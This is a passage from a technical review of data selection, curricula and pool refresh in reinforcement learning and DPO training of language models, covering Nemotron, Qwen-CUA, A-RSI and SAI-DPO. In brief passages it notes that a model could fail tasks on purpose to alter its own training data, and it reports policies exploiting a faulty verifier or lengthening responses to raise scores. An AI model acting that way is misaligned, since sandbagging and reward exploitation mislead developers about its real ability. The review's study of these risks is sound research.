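All these pass rates were measured before reinforcement learning. By the time the schedule reaches a task that the supervised checkpoint solved once in eight trials, the policy may be solving it half the time. The falling mean is therefore a forecast of how fast the policy will improve. This may explain why low targets are useful here even though Kim and colleagues got their worst result with a target of 0.1. Their target referred to the policy's current pass rate, while NVIDIA's refers to the starting checkpoint's. If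 the policy improves more slowly than forecast, late batches fill up with tasks it can't solve, and if it improves faster, they contain tasks it has already mastered.

To correct the forecast, NVIDIA waits until progress levels off, then tests the tasks again with the best checkpoint from reinforcement learning and builds a new curriculum from the results. The compute this takes is a good reason to wait for a plateau. At eight rollouts per task, the number in *Llama-Nemotron*, testing 350,000 tasks takes 2.8 million rollouts. A training step for Nemotron 3 Nano uses 2,048 rollouts (16 for each of 128 tasks), so one round of profiling would generate as many rollouts as nearly 1,400 training steps, without updating the model.

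### The comparison with random sampling

NVIDIA compared the curriculum with random sampling in runs that started from an intermediate supervised checkpoint and used the same domain ratios. With the curriculum, the model learned steadily across several domains. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that random sampling biased the model toward easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones effectively. *Llama-Nemotron* likewise reports more stable training and higher accuracy with its schedule than without one. These results favor ordering more than Campos's did, perhaps because NVIDIA ordered tasks by measured pass rate rather than by surface features of the text.

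However, the comparison tests how the trainer draws tasks, not whether measuring them again helps. Re-profiling at a plateau removes tasks that the policy now always solves, gives the rest new pass rates and restarts the schedule at the easy end. The policy also gets more training, so an improvement afterwards could come from any of these changes. To isolate the effect of the new measurements, NVIDIA would have to restart the schedule from the same checkpoint in two runs of equal length, one with the old pass rates and one with the new. Replacing tasks at random would be a further control.

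### Profiling in later Nemotron models

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes the first half of the scheme. NVIDIA dropped prompts that the supervised model answered correctly every time, ordered the rest by difficulty and trained on 21 environments together. The report refers to its predecessor for further details, and its description of the training doesn't mention a second round of profiling, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA repeated that step.

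*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes profiling before the main run and the same Gaussian curriculum. NVIDIA profiled repeatedly in a smaller part of the project, the training of a specialist model for command-line work. This was one of more than ten specialists, called teachers, whose token probabilities the main model was then trained to match. The command-line teacher learned from expert recordings of tasks that could take up to an hour, and NVIDIA re-profiled the teacher's data whenever accuracy stopped rising. The teacher's training method, PivotRL, concentrates on the turns in a recording where the policy is uncertain about the next action. Those turns change as the policy learns, which makes old profiles particularly unreliable.

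### Qwen-CUA: new demonstrations and a new pool

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), from the Qwen team and Xlang Lab, describes an agent that sees a computer only through screenshots and controls it only with the keyboard and mouse. The developers built about 40,000 tasks, each with a restorable starting state and a program that scores the final state between 0 and 1.

Both the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning tasks change between training iterations. The team first identifies demonstration tasks that the current model still fails and applications where it is weak. Updated teacher models produce new demonstrations for the failed tasks, people record additional work, and the team collects more data for the weak applications. After filtering the data for quality, the team trains a fresh supervised model on the new mixture.

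Each of these supervised runs starts from the same checkpoint, taken before any training on the demonstrations, rather than from the previous agent. The previous agent's gains carry over through the data, without any unwanted drift in its weights. The restart also makes old pass rates useless for choosing tasks, because the new supervised model has not gone through the previous reinforcement learning run and may fail tasks that the previous agent had mastered.

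The new supervised model therefore attempts each candidate task eight times. If c(q) is the number of successes on task q, the new pool is

Q_RL = { q : 0 < c(q) < 8 }

A task enters the pool only if one to seven of its eight attempts succeed, so this gate removes unsolved tasks, which NVIDIA's filter keeps for later. Some evaluators award partial credit. If only a full score counts as success, a task whose eight attempts all earn different partial scores has c(q) = 0, and the gate removes it even though its rollouts would produce nonzero advantages.

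Reinforcement learning on the selected tasks then produces the model for the next iteration. For each update, the trainer uses 128 tasks, launches up to 20 attempts per task and keeps the first 16 valid ones. Unlike the methods that filter each batch, it keeps groups of attempts that all had the same outcome. The pool stays fixed during a full run of 1,000 updates, which draws tasks 128,000 times. Even if all 40,000 tasks had been selected, each would therefore come up about three times on average.

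Testing 40,000 tasks eight times takes 320,000 rollouts, and a full run launches up to 2.56 million, so the gate adds about an eighth to the rollouts. Profiling 350,000 tasks for a run of similar length adds proportionally far more. However, each rollout is slow and resource-intensive, since it can last 100 turns and needs its own virtual machine. The full run occupied 512 GPUs for about five days.

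#### What the final run achieved

In the last iteration, the smoothed score on the training tasks dipped to about 0.49 early on, then rose to about 0.64. On a held-out mixture of tasks from several applications, the score rose from 0.734 before reinforcement learning to a peak of 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by the end. The team used the peak checkpoint for its later tests. Because it was chosen by its held-out score, 0.770 probably overstates the gain slightly.

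The rise of 3.6 points shows that training on the selected pool improved the model, but measuring how much the selection contributed would require a run from the same supervised model on unselected tasks or on the previous iteration's pool. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of 360 everyday desktop tasks, the finished agent scored 86.2, against 73.3 for the general model Qwen3.7, but that difference is the result of the whole development effort. The team plots scores for successive versions and warns that the slopes are not a controlled comparison, because the teachers, demonstrations, range of applications and reinforcement learning tasks all changed between iterations.

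### How often the gate is wrong

The gate rejects a task when all n trials have the same result. For a task with true pass rate p, the chance of this is pⁿ + (1−p)ⁿ, or one minus P(mixed). With eight trials, a task that the policy solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of being discarded as unreachable, and a task that it solves 98% of the time has an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of being discarded as solved.

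| True pass rate | Rejected, 4 trials | Rejected, 8 trials | Rejected, 16 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Some developers use fewer than eight attempts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to write olympiad proofs. It kept the 9,597 problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by a second language model. With only four attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of being rejected.

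The formula treats easy and hard tasks alike, but rejecting a hard task can lose more training signal than rejecting an easy one. In Qwen-CUA's groups of 16, a task with a pass rate of 0.05 would produce a mixed group 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a task at 0.98. The hard task is also likely to become more useful with further training.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives another reason to worry about the tasks with no successes. A policy with a pass rate of 0.05 or higher on a task will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Going by the measured rates, only tasks with no successes in the sample can still add to what the policy can solve in 256 attempts. But a task with a true pass rate of 0.05, which the policy can already solve, may also show no successes in the sample, and a gate like Qwen-CUA's removes both kinds.

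Keeping them would not help by itself, since a group of rollouts that all fail produces no update. *Reinforce-Ada* handles such tasks by giving difficult prompts more rollouts, and reports convergence up to twice as fast for the same total number of rollouts. Similarly, if a trainer gave eight more trials at the gate only to tasks that had failed the first eight, the chance of wrongly discarding a task with a success rate of 0.05 would fall from 66% to 44%, without doubling the trials for every task.

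Tasks that pass the gate can also be misjudged. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* applied its 128-answer check to problems with exactly one wrong answer out of eight. The error rate was below one in eight for 21 of 50 problems in one dataset and 12 of 50 in the other. A gate would have admitted all of these problems as partly solved, although some may have been close to saturation.

### Bringing back rejected tasks

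A later test gives a wrongly rejected task another chance to enter the pool. If its pass rate stays at 0.05, it has a 29% probability of failing all of three separate eight-trial tests, so it will probably enter at least once. Training on other tasks may also raise its pass rate. At 0.25, it would have a 90% probability of passing the next test.

This works only if the developer tests the whole reservoir again. After training, the policy in the 1,000-problem example still fails each problem some of the time, yet a gate with eight trials keeps only 549 on average. If the developer tests only those 549, a second test leaves about 427 and a third test about 367, even if the policy hasn't changed. Most of the problems lost have a pass rate of 0.9. Testing all 1,000 each time would again keep about 549, including many that the previous test had rejected.

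Mistral tested its whole collection of mathematics problems twice when it prepared data for its first reasoning model (*Magistral*, 2025). An existing model, Mistral Large 2, wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the developers removed the problems it never solved or solved too often. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest by reinforcement learning, then used that model to re-test the entire original collection, again with 16 solutions per problem. They did this because they expected the first test to have removed many problems that were solvable but too difficult for the weaker Mistral Large 2.

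They also used the second pass to look for bad reference answers, removing any problem where most of the solutions agreed with each other but not with the stored answer. Of 501,000 problems that had passed the format checks, 38,000 remained after this filtering. The stronger model served only as a grader, so this was a selection before the main training run and not a refresh during it, but the reason for returning to the full collection is the same as for a refresh.

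In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA readmits tasks without running separate trials, which takes less compute. After each epoch, it uses the results from training to remove problems with pass rates of 0% or 100%. It returns a removed hard problem to the dataset with a probability of 10%, in case the policy has since learned to solve it, and a removed easy one with a probability of 1%, in case the policy has forgotten how. About 90% of the training samples then contribute a signal. However, if the draw takes place once per epoch, a hard problem has only a 41% chance of returning within five epochs.

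Frequent re-testing matters more because pass rates often don't carry over from one model to another. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that the small model GPT-5-nano had failed at least once and tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on them with eight rollouts each. Almost a third (32.3%) moved between the unsolved, mixed and fully solved groups. Some of this movement must be sampling noise, because a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 would land in different groups 49% of the time if the same unchanged model were tested twice with eight rollouts.

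A task's pass rate also depends on the test conditions. In the same paper, raising gpt-oss-120b's response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that counted as hard from 33.1% to 10.6%, with no change to the model. A task can therefore look unreachable only because the trial ended too early, and re-testing under the same limit will not correct the mistake. A pass-rate gate also treats the measured score as the model's ability, so a model that failed tasks on purpose would alter its own training data.

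## Replacing the whole pool when its signal fades: A-RSI

Re-testing a reservoir takes many rollouts that don't train the policy. A training run already logs its own rollouts, and a trainer can check that log for signs that the pool is exhausted. *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the log only to decide when to refresh the pool. It draws the new problems at random from a reservoir, without testing whether the policy can solve them.

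Most of the A-RSI experiments train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. The problems involve geometry diagrams, charts, tables and counting.

### Programs that draw the problem and compute the answer

Before training, the base model writes a library of programs, which then stays fixed. Each program picks numbers at random, builds a figure or a set of data from them, draws the image, writes the question and computes the answer. A simple chart program might pick 18 and 11 as the heights of two bars, write a question asking how much taller the first is, and store 7 as the answer.

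One geometry program draws parallel lines AB and CD and a third line that crosses them at G and H. Another line from G cuts angle BGH in half and meets CD at M. The program picks an even number of degrees between 40 and 150 for BGH. Angle GMH is half of that, so a choice of 64° gives the answer 32°. The program also measures GMH from the coordinates of the points and rejects the problem if the measurement doesn't match the answer.

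The policy receives only the image and the question. Its answers do not affect the label, unlike in systems that take the label from a vote among the model's own answers. The 520 programs in *TRON* (2026), another collection of visual problems, also compute the answer before drawing the image, so the verifier does not need to interpret it.

A program can still contain a mistake. In a check of 1,927 chart problems, five asked for the "third highest" value when there was a tie. Liu and colleagues also recomputed the answers to 1,000 problems from pools used in training, and all of them matched the stored answers. That check covered five of the seven generators and used the stored data rather than the drawings, so it is weaker evidence that every drawing is clear than that the answers are correct.

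The programs produced a reservoir of 16,000 problems, of which 14,482 were available for training. Each new pool holds 194 geometry, 131 chart, 54 table and 21 counting problems. The method trains on no outside examples, but its designers chose the kinds of problems and their proportions to match the mix of questions in 12 evaluation benchmarks. Some of the vocabulary also comes from benchmark questions.

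### The trigger

Training runs in windows of 100 GRPO updates. In each window, the log records 400 groups of eight rollouts. From these, the method computes U, the number of different problems with at least one nonzero advantage, and a, the share of rollouts with a correct answer. Once the policy has spent at least three windows on a pool, the method replaces the pool after window w if

U_w ≤ 0.85 × U_{w−2} or a_w − a_{w−2} ≥ 0.10

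On the original pool, U was 239 in the first window and 195 in the third. The ratio, 195/239 = 0.816, was below 0.85, so the method replaced all the problems. Accuracy had risen by 7 points, which was not enough to trigger a refresh by itself. The policy kept its weights, and the window count restarted from zero. Training accuracy was 57% at the end of the old pool and 35% at the start of the new one.

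The trainer computes U from the groups that remain after a form of dynamic sampling with at most six redraws, so U does not count every useful problem in the pool. Since the log always holds 400 groups, a fall in U means either that fewer problems are filling the log, with more repeats, or that more of the groups have no signal.

The signal also depends on more than correctness. A correct answer earns 1 point, and putting the answer in the required box earns another 0.1. A rollout loses 0.3 if it doesn't end normally with a boxed answer, usually because it has reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. A correct answer always scores at least 0.6 more than a wrong one, but when all eight answers are wrong, the smaller terms can still give them different scores. If four wrong rollouts end normally with a boxed answer and four reach the token limit without one, they score 0.1 and −0.3. GRPO normalizes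 these scores to advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for four correct answers and four wrong ones.

This affected the second refresh. Over three windows on the first new pool, U fell from 196 to 163, a ratio of 0.832. When Liu and colleagues recounted the same log using correctness alone, the count fell only from 166 to 155, a ratio of 0.934. With that ratio and a 9.5-point rise in accuracy, neither condition would have been met. The number of problems whose signal came only from formatting or stopping fell from 30 to 8, which accounts for two thirds of the decline in U. The trigger fired mainly because the policy had learned to finish and format its answers on this pool.

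The rule could also fire on a policy that has learned nothing, because U collapses when every rollout fails in the same way.

### Five refresh policies

Liu and colleagues compared five training runs, or arms. All started from the same checkpoint, saved after 100 updates on an original pool of 500 problems. A refresh replaced the whole pool with 400 unused problems.

Two arms used *frontier selection*. The developers sorted related problems into tiers of difficulty and tested the policy on held-out problems from each tier. They took half of the new problems from the easiest tier with a pass rate of 70% or less and the other half from the neighboring tiers. In the arm that refreshed after every window, they adjusted the tier gradually, moving up when the pass rate reached 80% and down when it fell to 20%.

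The table gives average accuracy on eleven visual benchmarks, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The starting checkpoint scored 57.77.

| When the pool changes | New problems | Window 4 | Window 6 | Window 8 | New problems used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the trigger (A-RSI) | Random | 59.84 | 60.40 | 61.05 | 800 |
| On the trigger | Frontier | 59.76 | 59.83 | 59.59 | 800 |
| Every two windows | Frontier | 59.22 | 59.91 | 59.89 | 1,200 |
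| Every window | Adaptive difficulty | 59.47 | 59.74 | 60.64 | 3,200 |
| Never | None | 58.48 | 58.35 | Halted | 0 |

The run on the old pool stopped during window 7. A window needed at least 97 updates with a usable gradient, and this one had only 94 on both the first attempt and a retry. By then the policy was solving about 73% of the logged rollouts.

The comparison at window 6 is the best evidence for refreshing. A-RSI scored 2.05 points higher than training on the old pool, and all four refreshing arms scored at least 1.39 points higher. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues had also trained for another 300 updates on the old pool with four random seeds. The benchmark average changed by +0.45, −0.27, −0.38 and −0.63, so the lack of progress on that pool wasn't limited to one run.

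But the new pools differed from the old one in more than freshness. The old pool contained only geometry and chart problems, while the new ones also included table and counting problems. The developers had also filtered the old pool by pass rate and by how often rollouts ran out of space, whereas A-RSI's new pools were chosen at random. Accuracy improved most on counting questions, from 54.8% to 61.7%, perhaps because of the wider mix of problems. Replacing the old pool with unused problems of the same types, selected in the same way, would isolate the effect of freshness.

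An earlier experiment by the same group gave the opposite result. One arm kept a fixed pool of 300 problems, while another replaced 225 of them every two windows. The fixed pool scored 0.7 to 2.3 points higher in all five windows that both arms completed. Its score also rose, from 56.47 to 58.74. A static pool can therefore stay useful longer than the main experiment suggests, and partial replacement can do worse than no replacement.

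A saturated pool may also be recoverable. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) constructs incorrect rollouts for prompts that the policy already solves, which restores a contrast within each group. By step 80, the method had identified and reused 443 newly saturated prompts, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. That gain is measured from the start of training, so it doesn't show whether new problems would have worked better.

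### Did the trigger choose a good time?

A-RSI beat the arm that refreshed every window by 0.40 points while using a quarter as many new problems. But the two arms differed in both timing and selection, and Liu and colleagues trained each only once. Elsewhere in their experiments, two runs that had used identical pools for two windows scored 58.14 and 59.60, a gap of 1.46 points that is much larger than A-RSI's lead.

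With frontier selection in both arms, the trigger finished 0.30 points behind the schedule of one refresh every two windows. The selection experiments also allow a comparison with random selection in both arms, because one run drew a new random pool every window. After four windows, that run scored 60.29 and A-RSI scored 59.84, although A-RSI had used only 400 new problems and the other run 1,600. The trigger scored lower in both comparisons, but these differences are also within the observed noise.

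A-RSI's random arm couldn't have shown that the trigger was better than a timer. The trigger fired after windows 3 and 6, the earliest points the rule allowed, so a timer set to every three windows would have made the same replacements. The developers had also used existing logs to set the first refresh point, so the first firing was not an independent test of the rule.

The benefit of using 800 new problems instead of 3,200 depends on how hard problems are to produce and check. Here, a program can produce another 400 without human work, and all the arms make the same number of updates per window. The reduction would matter much more if each problem needed an expert to write it or a slow process to check it.

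### Random draws against selected problems

Surprisingly, random replacement did better than replacement based on difficulty. In a separate set of runs, Liu and colleagues changed the pool every window and varied only how they chose the new problems. The first three alternatives to random selection used eight trial rollouts per candidate.

| Rule for choosing new problems | Score after four windows | Difference from random |
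|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.29 | |
| Learnable band: 1 to 7 of 8 correct | 58.39 | −1.90 |
| Failure-first: 1 to 7 correct, image-specific failures first | 57.67 | −2.63 |
| Always wrong: none of 8 correct | 57.89 | −2.40 |
| Tier follows the pass rate | 59.47 | −0.82 |
| Tier follows the pass rate, with a rule for unfinished answers | 60.24 | −0.05 |
| Tier rises every window | 59.81 | −0.48 |
| Problems from all tiers | 59.10 | −1.19 |

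The learnable band is the same rule as Qwen-CUA's gate, and it should help if intermediate difficulty is best for training. But it trailed random selection by 1.90 points, more than the gap between the two runs with identical pools. The smaller differences in the table could easily be noise. All seven rules are also compared with the same random run, so if that run happened to do well, every rule would look worse than it is.

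The trainer's own filtering may partly explain this. Dynamic sampling already keeps most of a random pool's uninformative problems out of the updates, and selecting for mixed groups in advance repeats that filtering with older measurements. These experiments therefore show that random pools worked well when combined with filtering at every step, and they don't contradict the gains that Bae and colleagues got from such filtering.

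Liu and colleagues offer three explanations based on the training logs. They give the most weight to problems on which the policy reaches the token limit. In a random pool, 21.9% of training rollouts reached it, a larger share than in the selected pools. The stopping penalty has its strongest effect on these rollouts, so a random pool gives the model more practice in finishing. After four windows, 6.6% of test answers from the model trained on random pools hit the limit, compared with 12.7% for the learnable band and 14.3% for failure-first selection.

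The second explanation is that selection changed the form of the questions. The failure-first pool contained no multiple-choice problems, while the random pool had 222 and the learnable-band pool 227. This might explain some of the failure-first arm's deficit, but not the learnable-band arm's.

Third, random draws kept supplying useful problems. Each window used a new random pool, and the number of problems that gave a signal was 209, 180, 189 and 183. A selector would help more if random draws became mostly useless as the policy improved, but that didn't happen over these four windows.

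No controlled experiment has tested any of these explanations separately, but the first fits a pattern in the scores. At window 8, random selection led frontier selection by 2.67 points when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, and by 1.45 when the limit was 8,192. In an older set of runs, an even spread of problems beat a selection based on the policy's state by 0.74 points at 4,096 tokens, but by only 0.08 when the developers gave the unfinished answers up to 16,000 tokens. If a model trained on selected problems catches up when allowed longer answers, it was behind mostly because it left more answers unfinished.

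The difficulty measurements were also misleading. Among the first 6,000 candidates tested, 39% of the geometry rollouts reached the token limit. Others failed on format, because the model wrote an option's value in the answer box when the checker expected its letter. The strict grader marked 317 of 12,000 problems wrong much more often than a more lenient grader did, and 311 of these were multiple-choice geometry problems. A rule that selects for failures will include these cases along with problems that need better reasoning.

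Random selection also requires no rollouts. Testing all 14,482 available problems with eight rollouts each would take about 116,000 rollouts, the same number logged over 36 windows of training.

Research on text problems suggests that ordering them by difficulty has limited benefit. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, with difficulty set by the number of reasoning steps or characters in a puzzle. They compared uniform random sampling with several schedules, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, using the same number of updates for each. None had a consistent advantage on problems harder than those in training. The schedules were fixed in advance, so the results don't rule out a benefit from adapting the schedule to the policy's measured progress.

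Selection did better in *CircuitLens* (2026), which chooses mathematics problems using signals from inside the model. It beat random sampling by up to 2.9% on a varied pool but had no detectable effect on a pool of olympiad problems. A 7-billion-parameter model gained from problems with low scores, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained from those with high scores. A-RSI's reservoir comes from seven generators, so it may be too uniform for selection to make much difference.

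For visual training, *Revisiting the Data Sampling in Multimodal Post-training from a Difficulty-Distinguish View* (2025) reports that medium and hard samples work better than random ones, but in one of its comparisons each led on three of six measures. Whether random selection works better may depend on the reservoir and on what makes its problems hard, and A-RSI tested only one reservoir.

### Finishing an answer and correcting one

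A model can gain points on a benchmark without solving anything new if it stops hitting the length limit before finishing its answers. To see how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues split the refreshed model's 2.05-point lead over the old pool at window 6 between two sets of questions. On questions where both models finished their answers, the refreshed model did slightly worse, which reduced its lead by 0.60 points. Questions where at least one model hit the limit added 2.66 points, so they accounted for the whole net gain.

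The same thing happened over the full run. The developers drew 1,000 questions at random across the benchmarks and compared the public Qwen model with A-RSI's model after window 8. Both models finished their answers to 834 questions. Of those, training turned 52 wrong answers into right ones and 64 right into wrong, a net loss of 12. On the other 166, where at least one model left its answer unfinished, training produced a net gain of 59.

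One physics question, for example, asks for the length of a chemical bond, calculated from a spectrum. The untrained model went over the calculation repeatedly until it reached 8,192 tokens without an answer. The trained model still misread the spectrum, but it recalled the known length, chose the correct option and stopped after 1,759 tokens.

Better reasoning can also help a model finish its answers, since a model that finds the right approach needs fewer tokens. Training affects which answers finish, so the split can't measure how much of the gain came from reasoning. Training certainly corrected some answers that hadn't been cut off. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, accuracy rose by 2.1 points even though fewer than 1% of answers hit the limit before or after the eight windows. But across all eleven benchmarks, losses on other benchmarks outweighed such corrections among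 completed answers.

Raising the output limit can produce part of the same gain without any training. When the limit was raised from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the untrained Qwen model's average rose by 2.00 points. A-RSI's advantage over it shrank from 4.08 to 3.25 points, so about 80% of the gain remained. Nobody has tested the final model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which would let the untrained model finish still more of its answers.

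Training can reduce unfinished answers even without fresh pools or visual problems. *GlyphBench* (2026) trained a language model in its own environments and tested it on separate reasoning problems with a 32,000-token limit. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and training on mathematics or code also reduced it. For A-RSI, the stopping penalty is an obvious possible cause. Liu and colleagues have planned two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the penalty and one without, but report no results yet.

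### A second model

The effect was smaller with MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, another open vision-language model. At window 8, A-RSI scored 60.71, compared with 60.01 for the old pool. Refreshing every window gave 60.69 and every two windows 60.53, so the three refreshing arms were practically equal. The two fixed-schedule arms used pools whose difficulty was chosen for Qwen, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

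The trigger also fired after three windows on MiMo's old pool, where U had fallen from 245 to 153 and accuracy had risen by 14 points. One more window on that pool raised the benchmark score from 60.35 to 60.97, while a window on the new pool raised it only to 60.40. The old pool fell behind later. These are again single runs, but they show that the next window on a pool can still be useful after a large drop in U.

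On MiMo's third pool, U barely changed, from 152 to 150, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points. The rule would have kept the pool, whereas a three-window timer would have replaced it. This is the only decision on which the two would have differed. It came from a replay of the log at the end of the run, so no training result shows which choice was better.

MiMo improved mostly by correcting wrong answers to questions it already finished, whereas Qwen improved mostly by finishing more answers. Between the public model and window 8, MiMo's score rose by 1.63 points, of which 0.99 came from questions that both versions had finished. In a second set of test answers from the same two versions, such questions accounted for 1.69 points of a 2.21-point gain. Qwen's pattern is therefore not a general feature of this training.

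### When the checker accepts a wrong answer

Computed answers protect A-RSI from wrong labels, but a separate program must still decide whether a response matches the label. Liu and colleagues tested this checker with 16 kinds of response to each of 1,000 problems. It was wrong on 220 of the 16,000 responses, all to multiple-choice problems. When the correct option was B, for example, it accepted ambiguous answers such as "B or C" and answers that gave B followed by unrelated text.

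Such an error can make a problem look solved. Suppose the policy clearly answers B in six rollouts and writes "B or C" in two. A strict checker would accept six of the eight, and the group would give a signal. The faulty checker accepts all eight. If the rollouts also have the same format and stopping scores, every advantage is zero, and the problem drops out of U. The error also raises recorded accuracy, so it makes both conditions for triggering a refresh more likely to be met.

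The flaw had almost no effect on A-RSI. When the developers applied a stricter checker to 16,000 logged rollouts from five windows, only one score changed. Answering with two options also offered the policy little advantage, because the checker accepted a pair only when the correct option came first, and naming that option alone would have earned the same credit.

Checkers can make errors in both directions, and each distorts the pass rate differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use a simple model in which the verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. If the true pass rate is p, the measured pass rate is

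ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p

If the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers, a problem with a true pass rate of 0.9 appears to have a pass rate of 0.95, and the chance that all eight answers in a group are marked correct rises from 43% to 66%. If it accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, a problem that the policy never solves gives a mixed group 57% of the time, although the signal is pure noise. If it rejects a tenth of the correct answers, a problem that the policy always solves also gives a mixed group 57% of the time, so it would keep counting toward U.

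This model treats verifier errors as random. An error that the policy can learn to exploit is more dangerous, because its rate changes during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Training with that verifier gave a true accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct one. In such a run, logged accuracy would approach 100% and the signal would disappear. A-RSI's trigger would treat the pool as spent, but the policy could keep exploiting the error in a new pool with the same verifier.

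A low error rate at the start does not rule this out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that accepted numbers close to the right answer. One accepted errors on either side, and another accepted only the half of that range on one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training with it went worse, apparently because it steadily pushed the model toward errors on that side.

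Developers can look for weak verifiers before a problem enters the pool. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) does this for programming problems by measuring how readily each problem's tests accept incorrect programs. But an early audit can miss errors that only a later policy will produce, so Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the policy's own rollouts at the start and end of training.

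## Reselecting data between rounds of preference training: SAI-DPO

Preference training often runs in rounds, so developers can choose new data between them. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, which people or other models usually wrote beforehand. Iterative DPO makes new pairs from the policy's own responses in every round. In the version that *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. After training on these pairs, the updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

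This refreshes the responses but not necessarily the prompts. A developer can use the same prompts in every round or give each round its own share of a fixed set, as *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) does. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAI-DPO, a method developed for mathematics that instead chooses prompts according to the policy's current weaknesses. It picks from existing problems, unlike EVA, another iterative method, which writes new ones.

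Fresh responses help even without any selection of prompts. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total number of pairs constant and varied how many went into each round. Training in rounds improved performance, but the policy also learned to raise its score by writing much longer responses. Later rounds tend to add less. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), three rounds of iterative DPO raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.4% to 40.0%, then 42.2%, then 42.4%. AlpacaEval 2 compares responses to everyday instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. A method for choosing prompts therefore has to beat iterative DPO on randomly chosen prompts, not just the untrained model.

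### How SAI-DPO chooses problems

SAI-DPO selects its training data from NuminaMath, a collection of 400,000 mathematics problems. It sorts these problems into categories only once, before training. An existing language model tags each problem with the knowledge it requires, such as "trigonometric functions" or "prime factorization". A second model converts the tags to embeddings, and a clustering algorithm uses them to group the problems into 150 categories.

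Each round begins with a probe of about 1% of the data, sampled from every category in proportion to its size. The policy answers each problem eight times. The trainer drops problems with all answers correct or all wrong, then ranks the rest by difficulty, measured first by how many attempts the policy needs to get a problem right. If two problems tie, the one with more solution steps counts as harder, and if they still tie, the one with longer answers does. The harder half of the ranking becomes the error set.

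SAI-DPO uses the error set to decide which categories the policy should practice more. Each problem in the reservoir gets a sampling weight proportional to e + 1, where e is the number of problems from its category in the error set. Adding 1 keeps categories without errors in the draw. The trainer then draws 20,000 problems according to these weights to form the round's training pool.

Because e is a count and not a rate, the formula gives more weight to problems from large categories. Suppose one category has 8,000 problems and another 2,000, and the probe takes 80 from the first and 20 from the second. If 30% of the probed problems in each category enter the error set, the counts are 24 and 6. The policy is equally weak in both categories, but each problem gets a weight of 25 in the larger one and 7 in the smaller. The larger category's share of the total weight rises from 80% to 93%. Dividing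 e by the number of problems probed in the category would remove this bias.

The policy then writes eight answers to each of the 20,000 problems, and a program checks them. The trainer drops problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong, ranks the rest by difficulty again, and keeps the hardest 70%. For each remaining problem, it pairs one randomly chosen correct answer with one wrong answer. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO for two epochs, and the next round starts with a new probe. Rao and colleagues ran eight rounds.

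The SAI-DPO paper reports that the probe adds less than 1% to the time, which is hard to reconcile with a probe of 1% of the reservoir. That would be 4,000 problems and 32,000 rollouts, a fifth of the 160,000 rollouts for the round's pool. Probing 1% of the pool's 20,000 problems would fit the reported time better, but that is only 200 problems, or one or two per category, which is too few to tell a weak category from chance.

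### What the selection added

Rao and colleagues trained three models and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to competition problems. Their main baseline was iterative DPO with 20,000 randomly chosen problems in each of eight rounds. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The last two columns leave out AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems.

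| Model | Before | Random problems | SAI-DPO | Random, six larger tests | SAI-DPO, six larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.8 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Distill | 52.2 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 56.1 | 55.7 |

The paper reports a gain of 21.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B over its score before training. Training on randomly chosen problems gained 20.2 points, so selection added 1.1. That lead amounts to two more problems solved on AIME and two more on AMC. On the six larger tests, selection scored less than a point above random choice for two of the three models and slightly below it for the third.

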